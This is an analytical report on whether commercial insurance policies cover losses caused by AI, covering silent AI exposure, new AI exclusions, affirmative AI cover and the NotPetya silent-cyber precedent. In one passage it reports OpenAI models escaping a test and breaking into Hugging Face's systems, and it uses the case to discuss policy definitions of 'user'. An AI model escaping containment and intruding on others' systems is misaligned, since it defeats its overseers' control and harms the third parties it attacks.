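Sublimits for social engineering also reduce what insurers pay, and the US law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2025) warns that they are increasingly common. It also says that definitions of a "fraudulent instruction" should extend beyond email to audio, video and real-time messages. Otherwise, a company deceived by a cloned voice could find that its policy covers only written instructions. The law firm Ropes & Gray says deepfake fraud falls where crime, cyber and social engineering cover overlap. A victim can therefore try to claim on several policies, but may end up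 in disputes with more than one insurer.

The FBI's figures are compatible with a wide range of insurance payouts for email fraud involving AI. If insurers reimbursed a fifth of business email compromise losses (an invented share), they would pay about US$6 million of the US$30.3 million that victims linked to AI. If AI was actually involved in half of the US$3 billion, they would pay US$300 million on those cases, 50 times as much, though not all of it would be an added cost of AI.

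The complaints show how much the incident databases miss. Americans filed about 49 AI-related complaints with the FBI in 2025 for every incident in MIT's worldwide count. A gap that large supports Daum's claim that many incidents go "under the radar", even though one incident may cover a scheme with many victims and a complaint is only an allegation. But most of the losses behind these complaints seem to be of a kind that commercial insurers do not cover, which weakens his wider argument.

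Data on attacks against companies are closer to what cyber insurers pay for. Hinton reports that the security firm CrowdStrike found an 89% increase in attacks by adversaries using AI. That figure could rise without any increase in total attacks if existing attackers started using AI. Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026) is more useful because Marsh is an insurance broker and businesses reported the incidents. It also covers all incidents, so nobody had to identify which ones involved AI. But the timing alone does not show how many of the extra incidents AI caused or how much insurers paid for them.

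### What underwriters thought in 2025

Underwriters, who price insurance, were fairly calm about AI when the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed its members in mid-2025. Members could choose from 65 loss scenarios across ten classes of insurance and answer 31 questions about whichever they knew best. The association received 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters, and analysed the four scenarios with the most responses.

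Each scenario has a viability score, based on whether customers already use AI in the way described, how widely they do so, and whether the AI makes real-world decisions. It also has a magnitude score, based on how much of a typical policy limit one loss might use up. Both run from 1 to 5, and multiplying them gives an impact score out of 25. The association says only that between 6 and 19 people responded to each scenario, but its percentages fit the numbers below.

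| Scenario | Responses | Viability | Magnitude | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional indemnity: AI gives a client wrong advice or service | 19 | 2.82 | 3.80 | 10.72 (moderate) |
| Cyber: an AI malfunction stops a company's systems | 8 | 3.42 | 2.87 | 9.82 (moderate) |
| Accident and health: a self-driving car injures a passenger | 11 | 2.60 | 3.15 | 8.19 (low) |
| Product recall: AI designs or makes a defective product | 6 | 1.45 | 3.15 | 4.57 (minimal) |

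(Elsewhere in the same document, professional indemnity scores 2.73 for viability and 10.37 for impact. It has the highest impact either way.)

The association concluded that the scenarios caused "only a modest degree of concern", although respondents expected the risks to grow. Across all scenarios, 18% of responses rated customers' risk management as inadequate. This is the best evidence that AI losses might be small because companies control the risk, but it is weak because the four results come from about 44 responses, and one respondent accounts for 12.5 percentage points in the cyber scenario.

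The labels also make the answers sound milder than they were. In the cyber scenario, three of the eight respondents thought a loss could reach 15% of the policy limit, two chose 50% and two chose 100%. The score implies that the last person chose the lowest band, up to 2.5%. The average of these ceilings is 43% of the limit, or €4.3 million on a €10 million policy, yet the result on the association's scale is "minor". Moving from 1 to 2 on that scale raises the ceiling sixfold, while moving from 4 to 5 raises it by only a quarter.

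Respondents said the questions were difficult because insurers are far removed from their customers' use of AI and there is little claims data on what AI contributes to losses. It is therefore a bit odd that, in the professional indemnity scenario, 89% considered customers' risk management adequate, even though a third did not know whether those customers tested their AI properly.

Underwriters would have been just as calm if AI losses were large but recorded under other headings, since they see the same records as everyone else in their companies. The survey is therefore not evidence against Allianz Commercial's warning. It doesn't support the warning either, because the association asked respondents to assume that each loss was covered, and about the size of one event rather than the total for a year.

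The survey is also more than a year old. The association said that AI tools were not usually connected closely enough to a company's operations to bring its systems down. That will become less true as companies let AI agents act inside those systems. In 86% of responses, AI use was expected to grow within two to three years.

### Large but unseen, or small?

These records are consistent with insured AI losses that are already large but that insurers fail to recognise. They are also consistent with insurers having paid little because companies' controls work and much of the harm falls on people or events that no policy covers.

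The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) estimates that more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure lies in conventional policies that do not mention AI, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. Supporters of the first account often cite this estimate. AIUC sells AI insurance, so it benefits if companies distrust their existing policies. The estimate also doesn't show how large the total exposure is, and it could still be small. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes insurers' exposure to AI agents as "largely unpriced", a phrase that also appears in the account of AIUC's findings. The two may well share a source, and neither the phrase nor the percentage measures losses.

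By contrast, the law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. But they agree with Allianz Commercial that existing liability policies already cover AI. They expect the insurance market to cope with the losses, which it could do whether or not claims handlers had recognised AI's role in them.

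Better evidence could distinguish between these accounts. It would also have to distinguish good controls from a lack of insurance, since insurers would receive few AI claims in either case.

| Observation | If losses are large but unseen | If controls work | If much of the harm is uninsured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful re-reading of closed claims | Many costly AI cases | Few AI cases | Few AI cases |
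| Claims costs of heavy AI users, compared with similar light users | Clearly higher | About the same | About the same |
| Companies' own records of AI losses | Large, with insurers paying much of the cost | Small | Large, with insurers paying little |

Re-reading claim files would miss losses where nobody recorded that AI was involved, but an insurer's total claims costs include those losses. Suppose an insurer pays €500 million a year in claims on one line of business, and that total normally varies by €50 million. Hidden AI losses of €20 million would be too small to distinguish from the normal variation, but €200 million would be hard to miss unless other losses fell at the same time. Steady totals can therefore rule out very large hidden losses among claims already made, but not moderate ones.

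Very large hidden AI losses in cyber insurance were unlikely in early 2025, because the severity of Allianz Commercial's own cyber claims fell by more than half in that period. Marsh's data suggest that conditions have worsened since then. Hidden losses are more plausible in professional indemnity, where claims arrive late and underwriters in the EPIC survey say that AI cases are appearing.

To fill in the final row of the table, somebody would have to ask companies how much they lost, claimed and recovered. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes an incident database at NIST, the US standards agency, to supply the missing data on how often AI losses happen and how much they cost. The database would help with this question only if it also recorded who paid. The severity scale Mylius describes has a category for financial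 loss, but none for whether the victim or an insurer bore it.

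## Does a policy that does not mention AI cover an AI loss?

A policy that doesn't mention AI often covers AI losses, and these losses can be hidden in ordinary policies only because those policies pay for them. Many commercial policies have no wording on AI, and insurers call their exposure under such policies "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, writes that general liability, professional and cyber policies absorbed AI losses "because nothing in those policies said otherwise". That fairly describes many claims, but such policies don't always pay. An AI loss may fall outside a policy's definitions, or within an older exclusion about computers.

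### How courts read silence

A court starts with the insuring clause, the insurer's basic promise, such as to pay what the policyholder legally owes for an accidental injury. The policyholder has to prove that its loss fits that promise. The wording isn't unclear just because it doesn't mention AI. According to Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026), discrimination by an AI hiring tool, for example, may fall under D&O insurance or under employment practices liability insurance, which covers claims by staff and job applicants.

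A policy that does not mention AI can leave an AI loss uncovered if a definition assumes that a person did something. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Allen, a review of the incident with contributions from about 700 corporate security chiefs recommends checking how cyber and technology E&O policies define "user". If the word means only an employee or a contractor, the policy may not cover damage by a rogue AI agent, even without an exclusion.

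Once a loss fits the insuring clause, the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies. If the policy is silent on AI, the insurer has no AI exclusion to rely on. Even with one, the "grey area" Michael Daum describes helps the policyholder, because an insurer that cannot tell whether AI wrote a phishing email cannot prove that the exclusion applies. An AI exclusion would, however, give the insurer a reason to pay for forensic work to find out, which it has little reason to do now.

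If a policy term has two reasonable meanings, courts normally choose the one that favours the policyholder, because the insurer wrote the policy. This rule is called *contra proferentem*. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, which presents the case for policyholders, says that US courts also read promises of cover broadly and exclusions narrowly, so an exclusion applies only to claims that "plainly and clearly" fall within it. These rules help large companies less than small ones, because large companies' brokers often negotiate or even write the wording. English courts tend to use *contra proferentem* only when ordinary interpretation has not settled the meaning.

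The hardest cases have more than one cause, as many AI losses do. In *The Miss Jay Jay*, an English case from the 1980s, rough seas and a design fault together damaged a yacht. The policy covered external accidents and did not exclude faulty design, so the Court of Appeal made the insurer pay. By the same reasoning, a policy that doesn't mention AI should cover a loss caused jointly by a covered cyberattack and a company's dependence on AI.

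An exclusion can reverse that result. In *Wayne Tank*, a case from the 1970s, a company had installed unsuitable equipment at a factory, somebody left it switched on unattended overnight, and the factory burned down. The policy excluded damage caused by goods the company had supplied. The judges reasoned that even if the two causes were equally important, the exclusion would still apply. An AI exclusion could therefore remove cover for a loss that AI only half caused.

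US courts vary by state, but in property claims many look for the predominant cause of the loss. California has been more generous to policyholders in liability claims since *State Farm v. Partridge* (1973). In that case, a driver's pistol went off when his car hit a bump, and the shot injured his passenger. His home insurance excluded injuries from the use of vehicles, but he had also filed down the pistol's trigger, and the state's supreme court held that this separate carelessness was enough to make the insurer pay. Insurers can avoid such rules with clauses that remove cover whenever an excluded cause contributed at all, and many US courts enforce these clauses.

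### A ruling about Meta, and none yet on AI exclusions

These precedents involve yachts and pistols because there is no leading case on AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer at Lathrop GPM, made this point in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (July 2026). In December, Lyons still described the disputes as being in the future.

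The most relevant ruling of 2026 concerns social media. On 27 February, Judge Sheldon Rennie of the Delaware Superior Court held that Meta's liability insurers did not have to pay its defence costs in lawsuits over children's addiction to its platforms. According to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Loses Bid for Insurance in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2026), he found that the lawsuits alleged only intentional conduct, so there was no "occurrence", which in a general liability policy means an accident.

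An AI developer could face the same argument if people who say its chatbot harmed them also say the developer designed it to keep them talking. Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* questions why the intentional design of software should count differently from the intentional design of any other product. The law firm also notes that the ruling concerned the duty to defend Meta, not the duty to pay damages. That distinction probably doesn't help Meta much, because the duty to defend is broader, and an insurer that doesn't have to defend a case seldom has to pay if the policyholder loses.

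The ruling matters less to companies that only use AI. A warehouse operator doesn't intend its robot to misjudge a distance, so an injury from that mistake looks much more like an ordinary accident.

### Computer exclusions that also catch AI

The Lloyd's Market Association publishes model cyber clauses, which insurers add to many kinds of policy to make clear how far those policies cover computer-related losses. In 2024, the association reviewed how these clauses would treat AI, and it has since extended the review to clauses published up to November 2025. Many of the clauses define "Computer System" to include software owned or operated by the policyholder "or any other party". The association regards AI as a type of software, so a clause that excludes losses from computer systems can exclude losses from AI without mentioning it.

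The association rated the potential AI cover under each clause. The rating is "low" if the clause fully excludes cyber risks, "medium" if it either excludes them but restores some of the cover (a write-back) or grants cover with a limitation, and "high" if it grants full cover with no restriction specific to cyber.

A property policy that does not mention AI may still cover an AI loss, depending on how it treats cyber losses. Suppose an AI controller overheats a furnace and the factory burns down. A policy without a cyber clause would normally cover the fire. If the policy had a full cyber exclusion, the insurer could probably refuse to pay. If the exclusion had a write-back that restored cover for fire, the insurer would have to pay.

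The association warns that its ratings are only indicative, and a court could disagree with them. But they show that some policies that don't mention AI already exclude much of the risk of AI losses, so anyone estimating silent exposure has to read the cyber clauses too.

### What RAND found in insurers' filings

*The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, the RAND study by Romanosky and Robinson, sorts US insurers by how they treat AI. According to Hinton, the researchers read filings in SERFF, an electronic system insurers use to submit policy wordings to state regulators. They found that some insurers exclude AI, others expressly cover it, and the largest group has policies that do neither. An insurer can belong to different groups in different lines of business.

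The researchers used filings to identify the insurers that exclude AI, and counted the rest as silent. The filings came from the admitted market, in which states license insurers and review their wordings. Surplus lines insurers, which take on risks that the admitted market doesn't want, generally don't have to file their wordings for approval. Some of them adopted AI exclusions early, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from the Big "I", an American association of independent insurance agents. The researchers could therefore have counted an insurer as silent when its policies exclude AI. The opposite mistake is also possible, since an insurer that files an exclusion may never use it.

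A broad exclusion can leave directors without cover whether they exaggerate their company's AI or disclose too little about it. Explicit AI cover gives more certainty, but often only for a few named events. In RAND's view, a policy that does not mention AI might still cover a loss, but a dispute is more likely. Losses like those Allianz Commercial describes would mostly fall on these silent policies, and an insurer might pay without ever asking about AI.

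### From narrow exclusions to broad ones

Insurers usually add an AI exclusion through an endorsement, a document that changes the wording of a policy. The most widely available ones come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the data company Verisk that drafts standard policy forms for US insurers. ISO introduced three optional endorsements that took effect in January 2026. They apply to commercial general liability insurance, the basic American policy for harm a business does to others, and to a related policy for products and completed work.

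| Form | What it excludes if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the policy for products and completed work |
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |

All three endorsements depend on the definition of generative AI. As Big "I" quotes it, the definition covers machine-learning systems that can "create content or responses", such as text, images or computer code. The endorsements don't apply to AI that only classifies or predicts, unless a court interprets "responses" very broadly. According to Allen, ISO confirmed on 10 July 2026 that it was also drafting exclusions for agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions on their own.

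The insurer W. R. Berkley went much further in 2025 with what it calls an "absolute" exclusion for D&O, E&O and fiduciary liability insurance. Fiduciary liability insurance covers people who manage employee benefits such as pensions. The wording quoted in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* excludes claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". It applies to AI use by anyone, not only the policyholder. It also excludes claims over statements about AI, alleged breaches of AI laws, and failure to spot AI-generated content from somebody else. If shareholders sued a company's directors for being deceived by a deepfake, the exclusion would probably apply.

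Berkley defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Policyholder Pulse points out that this definition, read literally, could include tools that companies used for years before generative AI. A bank's credit-scoring model would be one example.

The word "alleged" also changes what the insurer has to prove. Allen observes that the insurer could invoke the exclusion if a claimant asserted that AI was involved, however weak the assertion. Claimants usually want the defendant to be insured, because insurance often pays the claim, so their lawyers would have a good reason to leave AI out of a complaint if they could. Broad exclusions may therefore make AI's role in some losses harder to see, even though they give insurers a reason to look for it.

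Nobody seems to know how many policies contain these exclusions. ISO's standard forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, according to Hinton, but the AI endorsements are optional and RAND has no data on their adoption. Joe Lam, who helped write the endorsements at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

Allen reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. Insurers don't have to use an exclusion once it is approved, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. George Lewin-Smith co-founded Testudo, which sells the cover that companies would need if their existing insurers excluded AI. He had expected 95% of insurers to adopt ISO's exclusions "immediately", but that looks wrong, since McMullin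 said in July that insurers were still weighing their options.

### One loss under a narrow and a broad exclusion

Lyons gives the example of an AI vision system that approves a whole run of defective products. In an invented version with one injury, a ladder factory uses a camera system to check brackets for cracks. The system misses a crack, the ladder collapses, and an injured customer wins US$2 million in damages. The factory's general liability policy has no deductible, and its limit is high enough to cover the damages. The factory's lawyers cost another US$300,000, which a US general liability insurer normally pays in addition to the limit.

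| Wording in the general liability policy | Is the loss excluded? | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | No | US$2.3 million |
| ISO's CG 40 47 | Probably not | US$2.3 million |
| Berkley's exclusion | Yes | Nothing |
| Berkley's exclusion, but the customer also blames a human inspector | Possibly only in part | US$300,000 or more |

(Berkley offers its exclusion for other lines, so its use here is hypothetical.)

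The camera system sorts brackets into good and bad but doesn't create content. Under CG 40 47, the insurer could argue that the label "good" is a response, but it would have to prove that the exclusion applies, and the doubt about what "response" means would count against it. Berkley's definition expressly includes decisions, so the camera system falls within it.

In the last row, the insurer may have to pay for the defence because US insurers generally must defend a whole lawsuit if any part of it could be covered. Whether the insurer also owes the damages depends on the state's rule for concurrent causes. A California court might treat the inspector's carelessness as a separate cause, as one did with the filed-down trigger, but the two mistakes here are harder to separate because both concern the same crack.

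If the ladder had been sound but a chatbot had written the wrong weight limit in the ladder's instructions, CG 40 47 would probably exclude the injury too. CG 40 48 would not exclude it, because that form applies only to personal and advertising injury. Shumaker's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes CG 40 47 as excluding harm "arising out of, or attributable to" generative AI, so the factory could still argue that the customer fell for another reason, such as standing on the top rung.

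Policyholders can also argue that an exclusion is so broad that it leaves the policy almost worthless. According to Policyholder Pulse, courts have often refused to let an exclusion "swallow" the cover the policy promises. The argument is strongest for a company whose whole business is AI. It looks weaker for an ordinary manufacturer, whose D&O policy would still cover a lawsuit over false accounts or a badly handled merger.

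Older occurrence-based policies still pay for injuries that happened while they were in force, even if newer policies exclude AI losses. Policyholder Pulse adds that courts sometimes treat a new exclusion as evidence that earlier policies covered the risk, because the insurer would not have needed it otherwise. An insurer could reply that it was only clarifying its original intention.

### Cover that names AI

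Some insurers sell affirmative cover, which expressly insures AI risks. Munich Re has offered one such policy, aiSure, since 2018, and Allen describes its trigger as an agreed measure of performance. For example, a lender and its insurer might agree that a model should misjudge no more than 2% of 100,000 loan applications. If it misjudges 3.5%, it makes 1,500 more errors than agreed. At €200 per extra error, the insurer pays €300,000, even if nobody sues the lender or shows that the model was defective.

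Other insurance products cover losses that start with a lawsuit, a security failure or a breach of the law. The descriptions below combine details from Allen, Hinton and Big "I".

| Seller | What it covers | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla | Poor AI performance, false output and regulatory violations | Up to US$25 million per customer |
| Testudo | Claims from others over generative AI, including financial loss, injury and infringement | For companies that use AI, not for those that develop or customise it |
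| AXA XL | Poisoned training data, misuse of data rights and breaches of the EU AI Act | Only for companies developing or deploying their own generative AI |
| Coalition | AI-related security failures and fraudulent payment instructions, including deepfakes | Does not cover faulty AI output generally |

AIUC offers up to US$50 million in cover per customer, and the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. AXA XL's endorsement would not cover a company that only uses ChatGPT, but Testudo wants that sort of customer. Buyers can therefore tell little from the label "AI insurance" about whether a particular loss is covered.

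AIUC's limit of US$50 million is half of the US$100 million that Allianz Commercial suggests for one serious case. That would be plenty for most firms, but AI developers need far more. OpenAI reportedly has up to about US$300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic warns investors a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

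Affirmative cover also makes losses easier to count. A claim under an AI policy is an AI claim from the day it arrives.

### Can insurers price the risk?

Insurers say they need exclusions because they have too little experience of AI losses to set a price. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026, in a passage Allen quotes, that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". Lam argues that exclusions keep cover available, because underwriters who cannot exclude a risk they don't understand may turn the customer away.

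In October 2025, the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, tested generative AI against nine criteria for insurability that Baruch Berliner of the reinsurer Swiss Re set out in 1982. Generative AI failed three outright, but Allen's paper gives two inconsistent lists of those three. Both include the maximum possible loss and the fact that customers know more about their AI than insurers do, but the third criterion is the frequency of losses in one list and their average size in the other.

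Allen illustrates the problem of size with losses that range from the C$812 that a chatbot's mistake cost Air Canada to Anthropic's US$1.5 billion settlement. This range is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two cases involve different kinds of harm and would fall under different policies. Insured fires also range from a scorched kitchen to a destroyed refinery, but insurers can price fire because they have long records for similar buildings. They lack records for similar uses of AI, and a wide range of losses would matter much less if they had them.

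Lawyers for policyholders reply that existing policies already cover many AI losses, and Abraham and Sharkey agree about liability insurance. The lawyers have an interest in disputes over cover, but their argument is compatible with the insurers' because an insurer can owe money for a risk it never priced, as Allianz Commercial's warning implies. Insurers that ask regulators for permission to exclude AI also concede, at least implicitly, that they might otherwise have to pay under some of their policies.

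### Would a lack of insurance slow the use of AI?

In his September 2026 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Gregory Allen argues that insurers often regulate new technologies in practice, because few companies want to operate without cover and insurers can demand precautions in return for it. Building owners, for example, follow fire safety rules partly because they couldn't otherwise insure the building. Allen says insurers are mostly withdrawing cover for AI instead of offering it on conditions, and that many companies will treat an uninsurable use of AI as almost forbidden.

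Contracts with AI developers make the problem worse. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A hypothetical small firm that pays US$6,000 a year and loses US$400,000 through a model's mistake could recover at most US$6,000 from the developer. If its insurer has excluded AI, the firm would bear the other US$394,000. Some developers protect customers against intellectual property claims, but Allen notes that this protection doesn't cover injuries, discrimination or fraud.

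Allen also uses a table from the Geneva Association that compares 14 AI risks with eight lines of insurance. Of its 112 squares, 90 are marked "Excluded", 13 "Available" and nine "Limited". He treats the table as showing that insurers are retreating, but most of the squares would show no cover for any set of risks. If eight ordinary risks were each fully covered by exactly one of eight policies, 56 of the 64 squares, or 88%, would still show no cover. The number of AI risks that no policy covers would be a better measure. Allen says there are some but doesn't give a total.

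His prediction about adoption is plausible but untested. Big "I" cites a report by the consultancy Bain that 95% of US companies use generative AI, so silent policies evidently didn't prevent its spread. The ISO exclusions have been available for less than a year, and a company may not notice one until its insurer refuses a claim. More than 90% of the corporate insurance buyers in a Geneva Association survey said they needed cover for AI threats, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. This indicates demand for the cover, but not whether companies would give up AI without it.

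Competition may also limit how far insurers go in excluding AI. McMullin expects many to adopt some form of AI exclusion but thinks others will charge extra to cover the risk, because customers who use AI everywhere may reject a policy that excludes it. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, has called for a more nuanced approach and warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh earns money by arranging insurance, so it has an interest in cover being available. Most commercial policies last a year, and Allen thinks AI exclusions could become the norm at the next round of renewals.

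## What happened when cyber losses were hidden in ordinary policies?

If AI exclusions become the norm at the next renewals, insurers will have moved much faster than they did over computer attacks. The industry calls that earlier problem "silent cyber", meaning losses from computer attacks or failures that companies could claim under property and other policies that did not mention such losses. A factory's property policy might promise to pay for damaged equipment and the income lost while it was out of use. If malicious code disabled the equipment, the insurer could owe millions for a risk it had never assessed or charged for.

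### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine. Attackers had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, a program that Ukrainian firms use to send tax data to the government, and tampered with its software updates. NotPetya encrypted victims' files and displayed a ransom demand. It infected more than 40,000 computers at the American drug company Merck, about 10,000 of them within 90 seconds, according to a New Jersey appeals court in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023). NotPetya reached at least 64 countries, including Russia.

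In July 2019, PCS, a unit of Verisk that adds up insurers' losses from catastrophes, put the insured loss from NotPetya at more than US$3 billion, out of an economic loss of US$10 billion. Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?* says that about 85% of the insured loss fell on property policies without express cyber cover. On a total of US$3 billion, that would be US$2.55 billion, leaving US$450 million for cyber policies and everything else. Artemis, a reinsurance news site, gives a total of about US$3.3 billion and attributes roughly US$2 billion of it to Merck, with US$1.75 billion under property policies and US$250 million under a cyber policy.

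The insurers knew what had caused these claims. When 40,000 of a company's computers stop working and display a ransom note, malicious software is clearly involved. Insurers had overlooked their exposure, but the losses were obvious as soon as they happened. NotPetya is therefore a good precedent for Thomas Lillelund's statement that AI exposure is larger than claims suggest, but a much weaker one for Michael Daum's statement that AI losses have already occurred without insurers recognising them.

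The total also depended heavily on which companies the attack hit. Two companies accounted for more than 80% of the insured loss, and Verisk says that without them, NotPetya would have cost insurers about as much as a bad hailstorm in one American state. WannaCry, another attack in 2017, did US$4 billion of economic damage but cost insurers only US$50–60 million. That was less than 2% of the loss, compared with about 30% for NotPetya. Counts of AI incidents may also be a poor guide to insured losses.

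Some claims came later. Shareholders of FedEx, whose subsidiary TNT Express was a victim, sued two years after the attack. Verisk warned that the case could add more than 30% to the insured loss, because FedEx had suffered about US$1 billion of economic damage. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2021.

### Merck and Mondelez sue their insurers

Merck had 26 "all risks" property policies, which cover any cause of damage that they do not exclude. The policies had a combined limit of US$1.75 billion above a US$150 million deductible. Merck claimed more than US$1.4 billion, according to K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023). Artemis's figure for Merck's property loss equals the combined limit, so it may be somewhat too high.

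The insurers relied on an exclusion for loss caused by "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its forces or its agents. Their consultant, Kroll, had concluded that people working for Russia had very likely launched NotPetya. Merck sued in August 2018, and that same month most of the insurers that later appealed formally refused to pay. Many others resolved their disputes with Merck during the case. By the appeal, eight insurers remained and US$699 million was still in dispute. Allianz's American subsidiary was one of the original defendants but was not among the eight.

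Merck won in December 2021. The trial judge stressed that insurers knew cyberattacks were becoming common but had not changed the wording of the war exclusion, so Merck could reasonably expect it to apply only to traditional warfare. DAC Beachcroft's *Merck prevails on war clause appeal* (2023) calls that judgment "sparsely reasoned".

The appeal judges upheld the result on 1 May 2023 and explained it more fully. The insurers had argued that "hostile" covers any government action that shows ill will or a desire to harm. The judges said that courts read exclusions narrowly and that this one required military action. They looked at earlier cases in which war exclusions had applied, such as a fire at a milk plant near Saigon that started when a military flare landed on it. They saw no similarity between those cases and an attack on a supplier of accounting software, whoever had ordered it. The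 judges declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover.

Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case, and did not disclose the terms. The dispute had lasted about six and a half years, although everyone agreed on what had infected Merck's computers.

The food company Mondelez brought a similar suit in Illinois in 2018. It claimed more than US$100 million from Zurich, which had refused to pay under a property policy, citing a similar exclusion for hostile or warlike action. The two sides settled during the trial in October 2022, also on undisclosed terms, so the court did not rule on the exclusion.

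Strictly speaking, neither company's policy was silent. Merck's policies counted the "corruption of any computer data" as physical damage and covered lost income if a malicious act stopped its computers. Mondelez's policy expressly covered damage from malicious code. Only the war exclusion did not mention cyberattacks. If Merck's US$1.75 billion does not count as silent, the silent share of the NotPetya loss falls from 85% to between a quarter and a third. Industry estimates seem to use "silent" for any cyber loss outside a cyber policy, and future estimates of silent AI could be inflated in the same way.

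The Merck ruling gives insurers a reason to address AI in their policies soon. It binds only New Jersey courts, but a judge elsewhere could apply similar reasoning to an insurer that knew its customers were using AI, left its policies unchanged, and then tried to stretch an old exclusion to avoid paying.

### Regulators ask insurers to measure and clarify

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, had noticed silent cyber before NotPetya. It reviewed the industry between October 2015 and June 2016 and wrote to firms that November. In July 2017, weeks after the attack, it set out its formal expectations. Its *Cyber insurance underwriting risk* (2017) defines "non-affirmative" cyber risk as risk from policies that "do not explicitly include or exclude coverage for cyber risk".

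The PRA expected insurers to assess this exposure across all their property and casualty policies and to reduce any part they had not intended to take on. They could charge more and cover the risk expressly, exclude it, or set a specific limit. An insurer could also include cyber cover at no extra charge, but its board had to confirm it had comprehensively assessed the possible losses. Boards had to review the silent exposure at least once a year, with stress tests for losses severe enough to be expected only once in 200 years.

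Only two of the 14 insurers and reinsurers in a PwC survey had data readily available to assess their silent cyber exposure, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Stephen Catlin and regulator warn insurers on cyber risk exposure*. The others relied on manual or proxy methods. When the PRA surveyed firms again in 2018, it found that they still had more to do. Intelligent Insurer's *PRA sets out plans for regulating silent cyber in 2019* reports that insurers blamed difficult market conditions, pressure from brokers, and a lack of past data, models and expertise. The PRA replied that these problems were not "insurmountable" and told firms to produce action plans by the middle of 2019.

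Lloyd's went further and made clear wording compulsory. *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures* (Dunn, 2019), a bulletin dated 4 July 2019, required every policy to either affirm or exclude cyber cover. The rule applied first to property damage policies starting on or after 1 January 2020, in classes including power stations, cargo, yachts and racehorses. Liability insurance and reinsurance followed in later phases. If local law prevented an insurer from changing a policy's wording, the insurer had to assume that the policy covered cyber losses when calculating its exposure. According to Lloyd's (2022), the final phase was completed in July 2021, more than four and a half years after the PRA's first letter.

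### New exclusions, and a separate market

The Lloyd's Market Association had model wordings ready by November 2019. Its *Property and Marine Cyber Clauses* (2019) lists four, an exclusion and a softer endorsement each for property and marine insurance. The property endorsement removed most cyber losses but restored cover for a fire or explosion that followed an accidental computer failure.

Excluding cyber losses was easier than affirming cover for them. A month later, the Lloyd's Market Association (2019) said that adding wording to affirm cyber cover "presents significant difficulties". An insurer that had never listed the ways a computer could cause a fire now had to decide which of them it would cover. Where that was too hard, an exclusion was the safer way to comply, so the rule probably favoured exclusions in practice, even though it treated both options equally.

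Progress was slower outside Lloyd's. In October 2021, three months after Lloyd's had finished, CyberCube, the rating agency AM Best and the broker Aon estimated what silent cyber could still cost US property insurers. Claims Journal's *Property Insurers Exposed to $12.5B in 'Silent Cyber' Losses, Market Analysts Say* (2021) reports an estimate of US$12.5 billion for a once-in-100-years loss. Of this, US$9.5 billion would come from ordinary claims and US$3 billion from catastrophes. The estimate came from a model and is uncertain, but there is no comparable figure for silent AI.

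Companies that lost cyber cover under their property policies could buy it separately. Worldwide cyber insurance premiums grew from a few billion dollars in 2017 to roughly US$15 billion in 2024. Ransomware and privacy laws also drove that growth, so the new exclusions caused only part of it.

Insurers then narrowed the separate cyber policies too. The Lloyd's Market Association published four model war exclusions for them, and Bradley's *Four New Cyber War Exclusions from Lloyd's Market Association* (2022) warns that their broad definition of "war" could give insurers wide scope to refuse claims. From March 2023, Lloyd's required separate cyber policies to exclude certain state-backed attacks. A company hit by an attack like NotPetya could therefore find the loss excluded from its property policy because a cyberattack caused it, and from its cyber policy because a government was responsible.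 The terms would be clear, but the company might have less cover than Merck had in 2017.

### Is AI a second silent cyber?

Some of what happened with cyber seems to be happening again. In *Large losses likely before AI becomes stand-alone insurance class*, Swift (2026) says a few large AI losses will probably fall on existing products before AI becomes a separate class of insurance. The law firm Fenwick says that silent AI is "rapidly reaching its end" as insurers revise their wordings. These are the strongest parallels with cyber. In both cases, a new technology created losses under old policies, and insurers responded with a mix of exclusions and express cover before they had good data.

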